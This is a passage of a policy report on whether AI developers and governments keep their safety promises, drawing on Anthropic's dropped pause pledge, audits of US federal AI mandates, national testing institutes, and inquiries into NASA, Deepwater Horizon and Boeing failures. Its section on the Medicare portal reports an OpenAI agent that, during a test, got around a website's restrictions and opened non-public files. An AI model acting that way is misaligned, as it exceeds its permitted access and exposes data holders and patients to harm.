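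Anthropic's own checks found several small breaches in the framework's first year, which it disclosed in 2024. One was a set of model tests finished three days late. The company judged that the breaches had posed little risk. Its new version of the framework also extended the maximum time between tests from three months to six, partly because rushing makes tests worse. The change may well have been an improvement, but it shows that a company can respond to a missed deadline by extending it, even when it reports the breach openly.

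The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a less direct role. According to Schuett, it can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The trustees own no shares, so they don't gain financially from a launch. The trust has appointed several directors, including Netflix cofounder Reed Hastings in 2025, but it does not appear to have removed one over safety. Choosing directors can change how a company behaves over several years, which is slow when executives may make a launch decision within days. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

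In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safety measures were inadequate. Under the 2024 rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the framework, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. If Anthropic followed those rules, the people responsible for upholding the pledge also proposed and approved dropping it.

An audit would not have caught this, because auditors compare what a company does with the policy in force. After the change, Anthropic could have kept training a model when the old policy would have required it to stop, and still passed the audit. The same could happen under the Accord, because the companies write their own minimum standards and could lower them later.

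Anthropic's defence was that pausing is a collective action problem. Suppose a careful developer pauses for a year and four rivals release equally dangerous models within two months. The pause delays the danger by two months at most, and the developer may lose its influence over how the others behave. On this view, a board that held Anthropic to the wording of the pledge would have undermined its purpose. Anthropic had also given some warning, since the 2024 version already allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer's recklessness posed a serious risk to the world.

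The argument against the change is that Anthropic already had powerful rivals when it made the pledge in 2023, and could have foreseen that a pause would hurt its business. This is again the problem of time-inconsistent promises. If a company can drop a pledge when keeping it becomes hard, outsiders have little reason to rely on its next one.

Both arguments are reasonable, and which is stronger depends on facts that Anthropic's directors were in a better position to know, such as how close its rivals were. It is more useful to ask whether a checking body could realistically have refused. If the board had rejected an earlier draft or demanded something in return, or if the trust had published its advice, that would be good evidence that the board was more than a formality. Requiring the company to wait six months before weakening a pledge would also help, because people who wanted to release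 a particular model could not then weaken the pledge for that model.

### Laws that require checks

Laws can make it harder for a company to drop a checking body, and some already cover AI developers. Companies can follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code comes close to requiring the three-lines model. Gomez and colleagues explain that its eighth commitment is to make somebody responsible for assessing how well the company manages severe risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Companies can choose insiders or outsiders as assessors. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

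California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to name senior staff responsible for compliance and hire an outside auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't require an annual audit. Illinois's SB 315 is also part of the effort to make safety checks compulsory.

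SB 53 makes a developer's voluntary framework enforceable, but only the current version. The developer may change it as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore avoid a penalty for breaking its pledge to pause by dropping the pledge first and explaining why. The penalty is also small for companies of this size. By the earlier formula, if detection is certain and the company stands to lose only the fine, a $1 million fine changes its decision only when the net cost of keeping the promise is less than $1 million.

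Compulsory auditing would at least impose similar delays on every developer. But banks that had to appoint a risk officer under the Dodd-Frank Act became no safer than other banks, which is a reason for caution. A law requiring companies to hire AI auditors would probably also need to specify what the auditors may see, which decisions they must review and who receives their reports.

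## Government AI bodies and government promises

Governments also make promises about AI that only they can keep, such as passing laws or publishing guidance for their own agencies. In the United States, laws and presidential orders assign many of these tasks to particular agencies, so researchers and auditors have been able to count how many the agencies carried out.

### Forty-five legal requirements

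Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, went through three sets of federal rules line by line and found 45 actions that agencies had to take. The rules were a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a December 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act, which Congress passed in 2020. All three were binding, unlike most of the pledges that companies have made.

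In October and November 2022, the researchers searched public sources for evidence of each action. When a requirement was ambiguous, they assumed the agency was at least making a good-faith effort. Even so, they could confirm only 12 of the 45 actions, or 27 per cent.

| Rules | Requirements | Confirmed as done | Unclear | Not done by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order on AI leadership | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
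| 2020 order on trustworthy AI | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

These counts are calculated from the percentages that Lawrence and colleagues published. Their text gives 11 as the number confirmed, but the three categories would then add up to only 44. Their table also seems to have the "implemented" and "not implemented" headings reversed, since swapping them makes the figures match the missed deadlines they describe. Because more than half of the requirements were unclear, the true share implemented could be between 27 and 84 per cent.

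Under the AI in Government Act, giving agencies specific tasks and deadlines was not enough. Four of the Act's requirements had deadlines, and agencies missed all of them. The government's personnel office was supposed to send Congress a plan for a new job category for AI specialists, and later to create the category and estimate how many such staff each agency needed. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees agencies' spending and management, was supposed to issue guidance on buying and using AI. Other agencies then had to publish plans for following that guidance, which they could hardly do before OMB issued it. The only requirement that the researchers could confirm the government had met was to create a new body, a centre of AI expertise.

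Deadlines seemed to help in the two executive orders. Agencies more often completed requirements that had a date and a specific product, though many were still late. For example, OMB issued a memo on regulating AI about 16 months after it was due.

The 2019 order also required agencies that regulate uses of AI to publish a plan. Five of the 41 agencies it probably covered did so. The Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section, while the health department's listed 11 laws that let it regulate AI. The researchers had to estimate which agencies were covered because the order left that choice to a White House committee, and a committee member they asked gave no answer.

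FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI* reports that some agencies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, that they hadn't known the committee had chosen them and so were unsure what they had to do. The White House science office replied that nothing in the order required it to tell them. These agencies were formally responsible, but making an agency responsible is unlikely to help much if the agency doesn't know about it.

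Agencies also had to publish a list of the ways they use AI. Of 49 agencies and sub-agencies already known to use it, 23 had published nothing. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from only three of its offices, and each of those offices named one person as the contact for all its entries. Another office, which had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020, was missing from the list. Lawrence and colleagues think it plausible that the three offices had put somebody in charge of reporting and the others hadn't. That would be rare direct evidence that naming a person helps, although the offices may have named a contact only because they were filling in the form.

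They blame the poor record mainly on a lack of technical expertise, staff and committed leaders, and say that vague rules made it worse. Fewer than 2 per cent of new PhD graduates in machine learning went into government in 2020. Their explanation is an inference, since they didn't measure whether agencies with more staff or more committed leaders completed more requirements. They also say agencies may have ignored the 2020 order because the president who signed it was about to leave office.

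After the researchers released their findings in December 2022, several agencies published the missing lists or explained why they had none, which suggests that attention matters too. All but one of the agencies known to have published a list belonged to a group of large agencies whose finances OMB has extra authority over. A year later, GAO still found enough unfinished work to make 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

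### The 2023 order and its repeal

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was much more ambitious, and assigned most of its tasks to named agencies with deadlines. *By the Numbers*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), introduces a tracker of the order's 150 requirements. Its compilers marked a requirement as implemented only if they found public evidence beyond the White House's fact sheet.

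Agencies appeared to do much better at keeping their commitments this time. The White House claimed that no agency had missed a deadline. GAO examined 13 requirements on management and hiring that were due by March 2024 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. After 90 days, Stanford HAI praised the government for being far more open than before. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards, had created a web page listing its tasks and deadlines.

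*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) compared the two periods. It found that 12 per cent of agencies had published the plan required by the 2019 order. Under the rules that followed the 2023 order, 30 of the 35 largest agencies (86 per cent) had published a plan or a statement that they used no AI.

The 12 and 86 per cent figures cover different sets of agencies. Nineteen of the 41 agencies in the earlier count were independent regulators, which answer less directly to the president, and none of them had published a plan. Leaving them out raises the earlier figure to 5 of 22, or 23 per cent. The improvement was still large, but smaller than a rise from 12 to 86 per cent.

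Named agencies and deadlines can't be the whole explanation, because the AI in Government Act had both and its deadlines passed unmet. White House monitoring is a more likely cause. The White House published progress in one place, and OMB told agencies to use a standard web address for their lists, so a missing list was easy to notice. AI had also become a much bigger political issue after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. These changes happened at about the same time, and nobody has separated their effects.

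Some agencies lacked the means to do what the order required. Axios (2024) quoted one critic who called $10 million "inadequate" and another who blamed the White House and Congress for underfunding NIST for years. Agencies had permission to hire more AI experts but struggled to persuade engineers to leave Silicon Valley.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending its requirement that developers of the most powerful models report safety test results to the government. Agencies could then abandon unfinished tasks without breaking a promise, just as Anthropic could decide not to pause once it had dropped its pledge to do so.

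Much of the system for overseeing government AI survived. In July 2025 GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten groups that oversaw or advised on them. The duty to list uses of AI also survived, because Congress had put it into law in 2022. New OMB guidance, which the Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation* summarises, pushes agencies to adopt AI faster but still requires them to manage the risks of high-impact systems. This fits Majone's argument that promises last longer when they are harder to undo. But the record of the AI in Government Act shows that a promise can stay in law for years without anybody keeping it.

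### Chief AI Officers

The 2023 order also required agencies to appoint a Chief AI Officer to oversee their use of AI, manage its risks and promote innovation. These appointments are the closest thing in government to a natural experiment in making a named person responsible for AI, since hundreds of agencies had to make one at about the same time.

By October 2024, 33 of the 35 largest agencies had publicly named an officer, but only 80 of all 266 agencies had. According to Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 89 per cent of the named officers already held another senior post, most often as head of information technology. Thompson warned against this arrangement. Part-time diversity committees did well in Kalev and colleagues' study, but the committees spread the work among several people.

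Few of the officers had much funding. About two-thirds of agencies made no specific request for AI funding in their 2025 budgets. Those that did asked for $270,000 on average to support the officer, roughly enough for one or two specialists. The Pentagon, an exception, asked for $435 million for its AI office, which also develops and buys AI.

Agencies have been quicker to create internal bodies to govern AI than to decide what those bodies should do. Of the 42 agencies that filed plans, 37 mentioned such a body, 14 described safeguards for generative AI (systems that produce text or images), and only nine explained how the safeguards worked. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a count in which nine of 407 AI-related federal funding announcements contained explicit safeguards.

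Recent audits show that an agency can have a Chief AI Officer and still fail to meet its obligations. The Small Business Administration has one, who also runs its information technology, as well as an AI council and a data board. Yet FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the agency, which had used AI since at least 2021, first published its list of AI uses in March 2026, two months late and more than three years after Congress made the list compulsory. Reporting had apparently not become anyone's routine task. Several people had held the technology post in quick succession in early 2025, and GAO found that the agency still needed to write down who was responsible for reporting.

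The Pentagon has an office for responsible AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that GAO found only three of the office's ten posts filled in February 2026. Two months later, 29 of the 64 actions in the department's responsible AI strategy were unfinished. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation that had moved the office under the Pentagon's head of research. The department's 2026 AI strategy puts speed first, so this may be another case of an agency neglecting the less visible of two goals.

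The division also runs a council where different parts of the military discuss responsible AI. It stopped meeting in late 2024 because staff were busy with other work, and started again in August 2025. During the gap, four parts of the department ran into problems that they thought more cooperation could have eased. A researcher could use the gap to compare the same organisation with and without a working council. If the Pentagon recorded when it completed each of the 64 actions, the researcher could check whether progress slowed while the council wasn't meeting.

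At a hearing in 2025, the congressman Don Bacon complained that the Pentagon had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", and GAO agrees. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that the auditors had already asked the department to put one person in charge of identifying its AI workforce, with a timetable, and that this hasn't happened. They now want the Responsible AI Council to have a written charter and the division to have enough staff, and the Pentagon accepts both recommendations. But the auditors based their advice on interviews and professional judgement, and didn't compare offices with and without a clear owner.

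### One year of the AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan. Most of its 103 recommendations name an agency to do the work, but few have a deadline. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all of them against public evidence up to 27 August 2026.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
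| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute broadly sympathetic to the plan, considers this significant progress. The figures can't be compared directly with GAO's 13 out of 13 for the 2023 order, because GAO chose tasks that were already due, while many of the plan's goals, such as expanding the electricity grid, would take any government years.

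Agencies did best on tasks they could complete by publishing something, such as guidance, requests for information or calls for grant applications. They did worse on tasks that needed construction, money from Congress, or agreement with companies and other governments. Biber's theory of competing goals predicts this pattern. Even the seven completed recommendations count as complete because an agency produced a document or a programme, regardless of its results.

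Some of the slow items matter for safety. One was to strengthen checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA, which a terrorist could use to make a virus. Under the plan, the White House science office was to bring these companies together to share information about suspicious customers. Although the task had been assigned to a specific office, the Wilson Center found no sign a year later that a system for sharing this information existed. Some of this work may be secret.

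Federal agencies have gained access to AI faster than they have recorded what they learn from buying it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, has made it easier for agencies to get commercial AI systems. The Office of Management and Budget wanted agencies to share what they learned through an online library that GSA runs. But when the Government Accountability Office reviewed AI purchases at four agencies, officials at all four, including GSA, said they weren't ready to contribute, according to FedScoop's *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says*. The agencies' policies didn't require them to collect any lessons.

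### Institutes that test models

Britain, the United States, the European Union and Australia each have a body that specialises in advanced AI. These bodies differ widely in funding and power, and the promises connected to them also vary widely.

| Body | Money at the start | Power over companies | What it has delivered | Wider promise or plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (2023) | £100 million | None; companies choose to give access | Tests of leading models, some before release | A law on the most powerful models: not passed |
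| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2023) | Up to $10 million in its first full year | None; companies choose to give access | Published tests, including of three Chinese models | Use of its findings across government: not yet visible |
| EU AI Office (2024) | About €46 million | Since August 2026, can demand information and changes; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | A code of practice for developers, about ten weeks late | Rules for high-risk uses of AI: postponed |
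| Australian AI Safety Institute (2026) | A$29.9 million, about £15 million | None | Too new to judge | Compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI: dropped |

The British AI Safety Institute began as a taskforce before the Bletchley summit and changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Most of the developers that had agreed to give it early access to their models were reportedly slow to do so, but by the end of 2024 it and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The institute therefore recovered from a poor start at its own task of testing models, even though it had no legal power.

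The government's wider promise was to pass a law. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate within about a year to make the companies' testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence. He moved to another department in September 2025. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which uses information up to August 2026, describes the UK as still relying on its existing regulators for each sector.

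Blaming the institute for this would be unfair, because ministers made the promise and the institute can't introduce a bill or find time for one in Parliament. But Britain would score high on the number of models its institute had tested and zero on its promise to legislate. A named person was also responsible for the law for over a year, but changed jobs before delivering it.

The American body began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is part of NIST and, like the British institute, depends on companies to cooperate. It survived under a president who had revoked the order behind much of its early work, which suggests that a body can outlast the policy it was meant to serve, though with different priorities. The Wilson Center lists the American body's published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary study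 with the British institute of how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. All three models come from Chinese companies, so these reports do not show whether American developers are keeping their pledges.

The Wilson Center considers these evaluations among the plan's clearer successes because several reports show that the testing center has a working programme of tests. But the Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies use the results when they buy AI or protect power stations and other critical infrastructure. Many other agencies are responsible for acting on the testing center's findings.

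The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and has powers the others lack. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and require changes. The Commission can fine companies that refuse, which greatly increases what a company can lose by breaking the rules. The powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

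The Commission's record on its own deadlines is mixed. The code of practice for general-purpose AI was due in May 2025 and came out that July. Prabhakar and colleagues note that a 2026 regulation changed the timetable for several of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU pushed these duties back partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. Outside organisations write those standards, so a stronger AI Office might not have prevented the delay.

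Australia announced its institute in November 2025, two years after Britain's, with about a seventh of Britain's initial funding. The sums cover different periods, but the gap is large enough to affect what the institute can do, because testing an advanced model takes specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. The institute might still be good value if it concentrates on using other countries' tests, but it shouldn't be expected to produce as many of its own.

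Within weeks of that announcement, the Australian government dropped its proposal for compulsory safeguards on high-risk AI and said it would rely mostly on existing laws. A sceptic could see the institute as an easy substitute for rules. It is just as possible that ministers had already turned against new rules and the institute was the part of the safety agenda they still wanted. Either way, a count of countries with a safety institute would have shown Australia improving just as its government dropped a stronger measure.

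Four bodies are too few to show whether money or legal power leads to better delivery. The body with the most legal power has missed deadlines, and the British body delivered tests with no legal power, but their tasks differ too much for either fact to be strong evidence.

### What the country indices measure

Data from indices that cover many countries could in principle settle whether putting a specific body in charge of AI safety makes governments keep their promises. The largest such index, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), covers 135 countries from November 2023 to September 2025. Local researchers looked for government frameworks (laws, policies or strategies) on subjects such as children's rights, safety and public procurement. They then looked for evidence that the government had acted on each framework.

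They found such evidence in 55 per cent of cases, and in 45 per cent in developing countries. Only 28 countries had set up an independent oversight body as part of this work, and 22 had a system for monitoring results, while 70 had held training courses or workshops. A government could therefore count towards the 55 per cent because it had organised a workshop.

The index is a poor test of whether oversight bodies lead countries to implement more of their frameworks, because it counts creating such a body as a form of implementation. The 28 countries with oversight bodies would score higher even if the bodies never did anything. Adams and colleagues rely mainly on simple counts of this kind, which can show how rare oversight bodies are but not whether they help.

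Their data could support a better test, because the researchers also recorded whether each framework had an implementing body, a budget and a monitoring plan. The country data are free to download. Somebody could compare frameworks that name a body with others from the same country that don't, without counting the creation of the body as implementation. That would control for differences between rich and poor countries, or between keen and reluctant governments. But a government might name a body for the frameworks it cares about most, and the comparison wouldn't control for that.

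The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that most did well on institutions, but fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. So many of these governments have an organisation in place but no dependable way for it to learn that something has gone wrong. The assessment measures how prepared a country is, not whether it has kept a particular promise.

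Prabhakar and colleagues compare policies in seven countries and the EU, and one of their criteria is whether the responsible institutions can carry out what the policies promise. They say they judge the policies as written and don't estimate whether enforcement works. A country could therefore score well by giving a ministry a clear mandate that the ministry then ignores, much as happened with the AI in Government Act.

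### A plan that can be checked

North Carolina's AI roadmap gives each of its 25 recommendations an owner and a deadline. This makes it unusually easy for anyone to check whether a recommendation was carried out on time and, if not, who was responsible.

The roadmap won't show whether having an owner helps, because all 25 recommendations have one. A researcher could learn more by recording now, before results are known, how much staff time and money each owner has and whether it can finish the task without anyone else's approval. *Between Niti and Nyaya* describes how a person's ability to challenge a decision about their benefits can depend at once on a governor's office, an advisory council, a legislative committee and an agency's budget. If recommendations that depend on several bodies fail much more often than those an owner can complete alone, the state would learn that it had made people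 responsible for tasks they didn't control.

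## Inquiries into failures where a responsible body existed

Anyone can check whether a North Carolina state agency met its deadline, but it is harder for outsiders to learn why an agency missed one. After a disaster, official investigators can question staff under oath and read their emails, so they can often trace how far a warning got. They did this after the loss of two space shuttles, a huge oil spill and two airliner crashes. In each case, somebody was already in charge of safety. Documents and testimony from Australia now allow a similar, though less complete, account of an incident involving an OpenAI agent.

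### NASA's safety offices

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. NASA had staff whose job was to notice this kind of problem, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) realised after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned these staff.

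NASA's chief engineer was formally responsible for safety, reliability and quality across the agency. Of his staff of 20, one person spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. The Marshall Space Flight Center was responsible for the boosters, and its head of quality reported to the director in charge of developing the hardware. The quality staff at Marshall shrank while NASA was launching more shuttles.

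Marshall's own records contained evidence of the danger, but nobody had assembled it. Hot gas had damaged or leaked past the O-rings in this type of joint on one of the first nine flights and on more than half of later flights. The head of quality later said that if his staff had assembled the data properly, the pattern "just jumps off the page at you".

Some warnings also stayed inside Marshall. After unexpectedly severe damage to another joint in 1985, Marshall placed a launch constraint on the next six flights, which meant the problem was serious enough to justify not launching. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell the shuttle programme's managers in Houston, but it didn't. A 1983 rule change had ended Marshall's duty to report most flight safety problems to Houston. Houston's director of safety had proposed the change, and later said he was trying to streamline the system.

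On a call the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative. The Rogers Commission concluded that an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident. This is plausible, but the managers who overruled the engineers might have overruled a safety officer too. The safety staff probably had a better chance of preventing it in the two years before, when they could have shown managers the trend without delaying a launch.

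The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office at NASA headquarters with direct authority throughout the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it checked. NASA replied that it had established the office under a new associate administrator, who reported directly to the head of the agency. At that point, a reviewer could have marked the recommendation as complete.

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a safety system with many of the old faults. The associate administrator set policy and gave advice, but had no direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety work. Safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for most of their funding, although Congress's auditors had objected to this in 1990. Each programme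 decided how much safety work to "buy" from the local safety office. One official in Houston held four safety roles at different levels of NASA, so he had to assess his own activities independently. A contract signed in 1996 had also moved many safety duties to a private company.

Foam from Columbia's fuel tank hit its left wing 82 seconds after launch, and NASA staff saw the impact on film the next day. Engineers started three separate requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, and managers turned them down. The managers wanted proof that the crew was in danger, which the engineers could hardly provide without the pictures. Safety representatives attended the relevant meetings, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found them "present but passive". When somebody asked the most senior safety official at headquarters about getting pictures, he deferred to the programme's managers.

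This may have cost the crew their lives. NASA later estimated that if managers had learned of the damage in the first week, they might have been able to send another shuttle to rescue the crew.

NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. But safety staff were unlikely to use that authority against the managers who paid for their work. They also lacked the means to do their own detailed analyses, so they usually knew less than the people they were supposed to challenge. The board wanted a separate engineering authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for costs or schedules. It would own the technical standards and be the only body that could grant exceptions to them.

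### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, had its own power to refuse drilling permits, inspect rigs and write safety rules. It also leased areas of seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the revenue.

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while working on a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. The well leaked about four million barrels of oil over 87 days. The presidential commission on the spill found that the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, had no rule requiring the pressure test that the rig's crew misread shortly before the explosion. The agency had also been considering since 1991 whether to make companies adopt a full safety management system, and had still not required one. Its budget had not kept up with the growth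 of deepwater drilling.

*Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* (Honigsberg, 2011) traces the conflict to 1982, when Interior Secretary James Watt combined revenue collection and safety oversight in one agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS). Honigsberg accuses MMS of granting permits that violated its own regulations, giving hundreds of exemptions and letting companies draft the rules. This fits Biber's theory of competing goals, since MMS could count its revenue but not the blowouts it had prevented.

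The political scientist Christopher Carrigan thinks the combined mission explains much less than this. He reinterprets the behaviour of MMS in *Captured by Disaster?* (2014), and The Regulatory Review summarises his argument in *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). The worst scandals at MMS involved staff who took gifts from oil companies or had sexual relationships with people in the industry. Most of this misconduct took place in the unit that collected revenue in the form of oil and gas, which did different work from the safety offices and was in a different location. The Regulatory Review notes that MMS had trouble passing even production figures between its offices. Carrigan also argued that if revenue collection had been undermining regulation, congressional oversight would probably have shown signs of it.

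His evidence is strong against the claim that corrupt revenue staff influenced rig inspectors. It is weaker against the claim that the agency's leaders favoured drilling, because the same leaders ran both revenue collection and inspections, and inspectors in a separate building could still depend on a director who cared more about revenue than safety.

Politicians may have mattered more than either. *Why Agencies Fail*, an academic's blog post about an interview with Chris Oynes, the former head of the MMS office for the Gulf, argues that the agency sped up permits because members of Congress from the region expected it to. If that is right, a separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure. The government split MMS after the spill, but this did not change what those politicians wanted.

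Carrigan doesn't think combined missions are harmless. He wrote the study that found worse performance in US agencies with more programmes, and also developed the model in which splitting an agency can make coordination harder. His later book discusses when a regulator should have one task or several.

Critics may also have looked for a large fault in MMS because the spill was so large. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan puts it at more than ten times the size of the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill. But the presidential commission, as quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017), called "failure of industry management" the clear root cause. An oversight body can make an accident more likely by missing a company's mistakes, but the accident still depends on the company making them.

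### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a faulty sensor reading caused new flight-control software, known as MCAS, to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for certifying that the aircraft was safe, but it had delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. About 1,500 people did this work at Boeing, and an FAA office of a little over 40 people oversaw them.

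A US House committee published its investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2020. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control software, activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and got the FAA's permission to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

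Boeing's 2016 survey suggests why its employees might have kept quiet. Of the employees who represented the FAA and replied to the survey, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees had a formal duty to the FAA, but Boeing decided their pay and promotions.

Delegation helps explain why the FAA didn't understand the danger before the first crash, but not what it did afterwards. After that crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It could have grounded the aircraft immediately, but it let airlines keep flying them while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

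Defenders of delegation usually argue that a regulator could never hire enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. The FAA had also delegated work for decades while flying became much safer. Its mistake seems to have been delegating the checks on a new and dangerous feature without making sure it would hear about bad results. The auditors that companies hire under the 2026 Accord will also depend on those companies for their income, but no regulator has the power to take over their work.

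### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicine during an internal test. It got around restrictions on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

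The delay in telling the government caused more anger than the damage did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates, using nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 55 |
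| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 93 |

The released documents put the agent's access in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, which would shorten each count by a day.

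OpenAI's security team recorded the incident and sent the email. Nobody has publicly named who was responsible for notifying the government or who decided to wait, so it's unclear whether nobody at OpenAI had this task or the person who had it was too slow.

OpenAI is not known to have publicly promised, before the incident, to notify victims within a fixed time. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that on 16 September, six days after its email, the company published a framework for reporting such incidents. Cases that affect other organisations go on a "Slow Track", for which OpenAI intends to publish a first notice "as soon as possible". Anyone put in charge of that promise would find it easy to keep, because it doesn't specify a number of days.

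ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave an Australian parliamentary committee much the same reason in October, but he admitted that the response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI should have informed the people affected much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had learned to send a warning even with incomplete information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

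OpenAI's staff were searching the records of billions of test and training runs, and by October the company had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. But a short warning about the portal would not have required all the facts. Someone with a three-day deadline could have sent one by mid-August, which would have cut the delay from 84 days to 58. Most of those 58 days passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed the problem, and only better monitoring would have shortened that time.

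At the same hearing, Kwon said the share of OpenAI's compute going to alignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". That sounds like less than the 20 per cent the company promised in 2023, though the two figures may not cover the same work.

The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They took four more days to confirm the weakness, and rated its impact as low. The AI Safety Institute heard nothing until a minister's adviser asked whether Services Australia had contacted it and suggested doing so soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". This exchange suggests that contacting the institute was not yet a routine part of responding to an AI incident, though telling it earlier might not have changed much, because the portal had been offline for four days by then.

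Australia is considering a law that would make companies report AI security incidents, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome one. Such a law would do the most good if it set a deadline and named a government office to receive the reports.

### Where responsibility broke down

| Case | No authority | Dependent budget | Conflicting mission | Information not passed up | Responsibility delegated back |
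|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | In practice | Yes | Yes, through the safety staff's supervisors | Yes | Partly: safety offices answered to those they checked |
| Columbia | In practice | Yes | Yes, in one official's four roles | Yes | Yes, to a contractor |
| Deepwater Horizon | No | No, but too small | Yes, though Carrigan doubts it mattered much | Not clearly | Partly: companies helped to write the rules |
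| 737 MAX | No, the FAA could ground the aircraft | Yes, for the Boeing staff who did the checks | Yes, for the same staff | Yes | Yes |
| Medicare portal | Unknown at OpenAI; the Australian institute had none | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, in OpenAI and in the government | Yes, OpenAI decided when to report |

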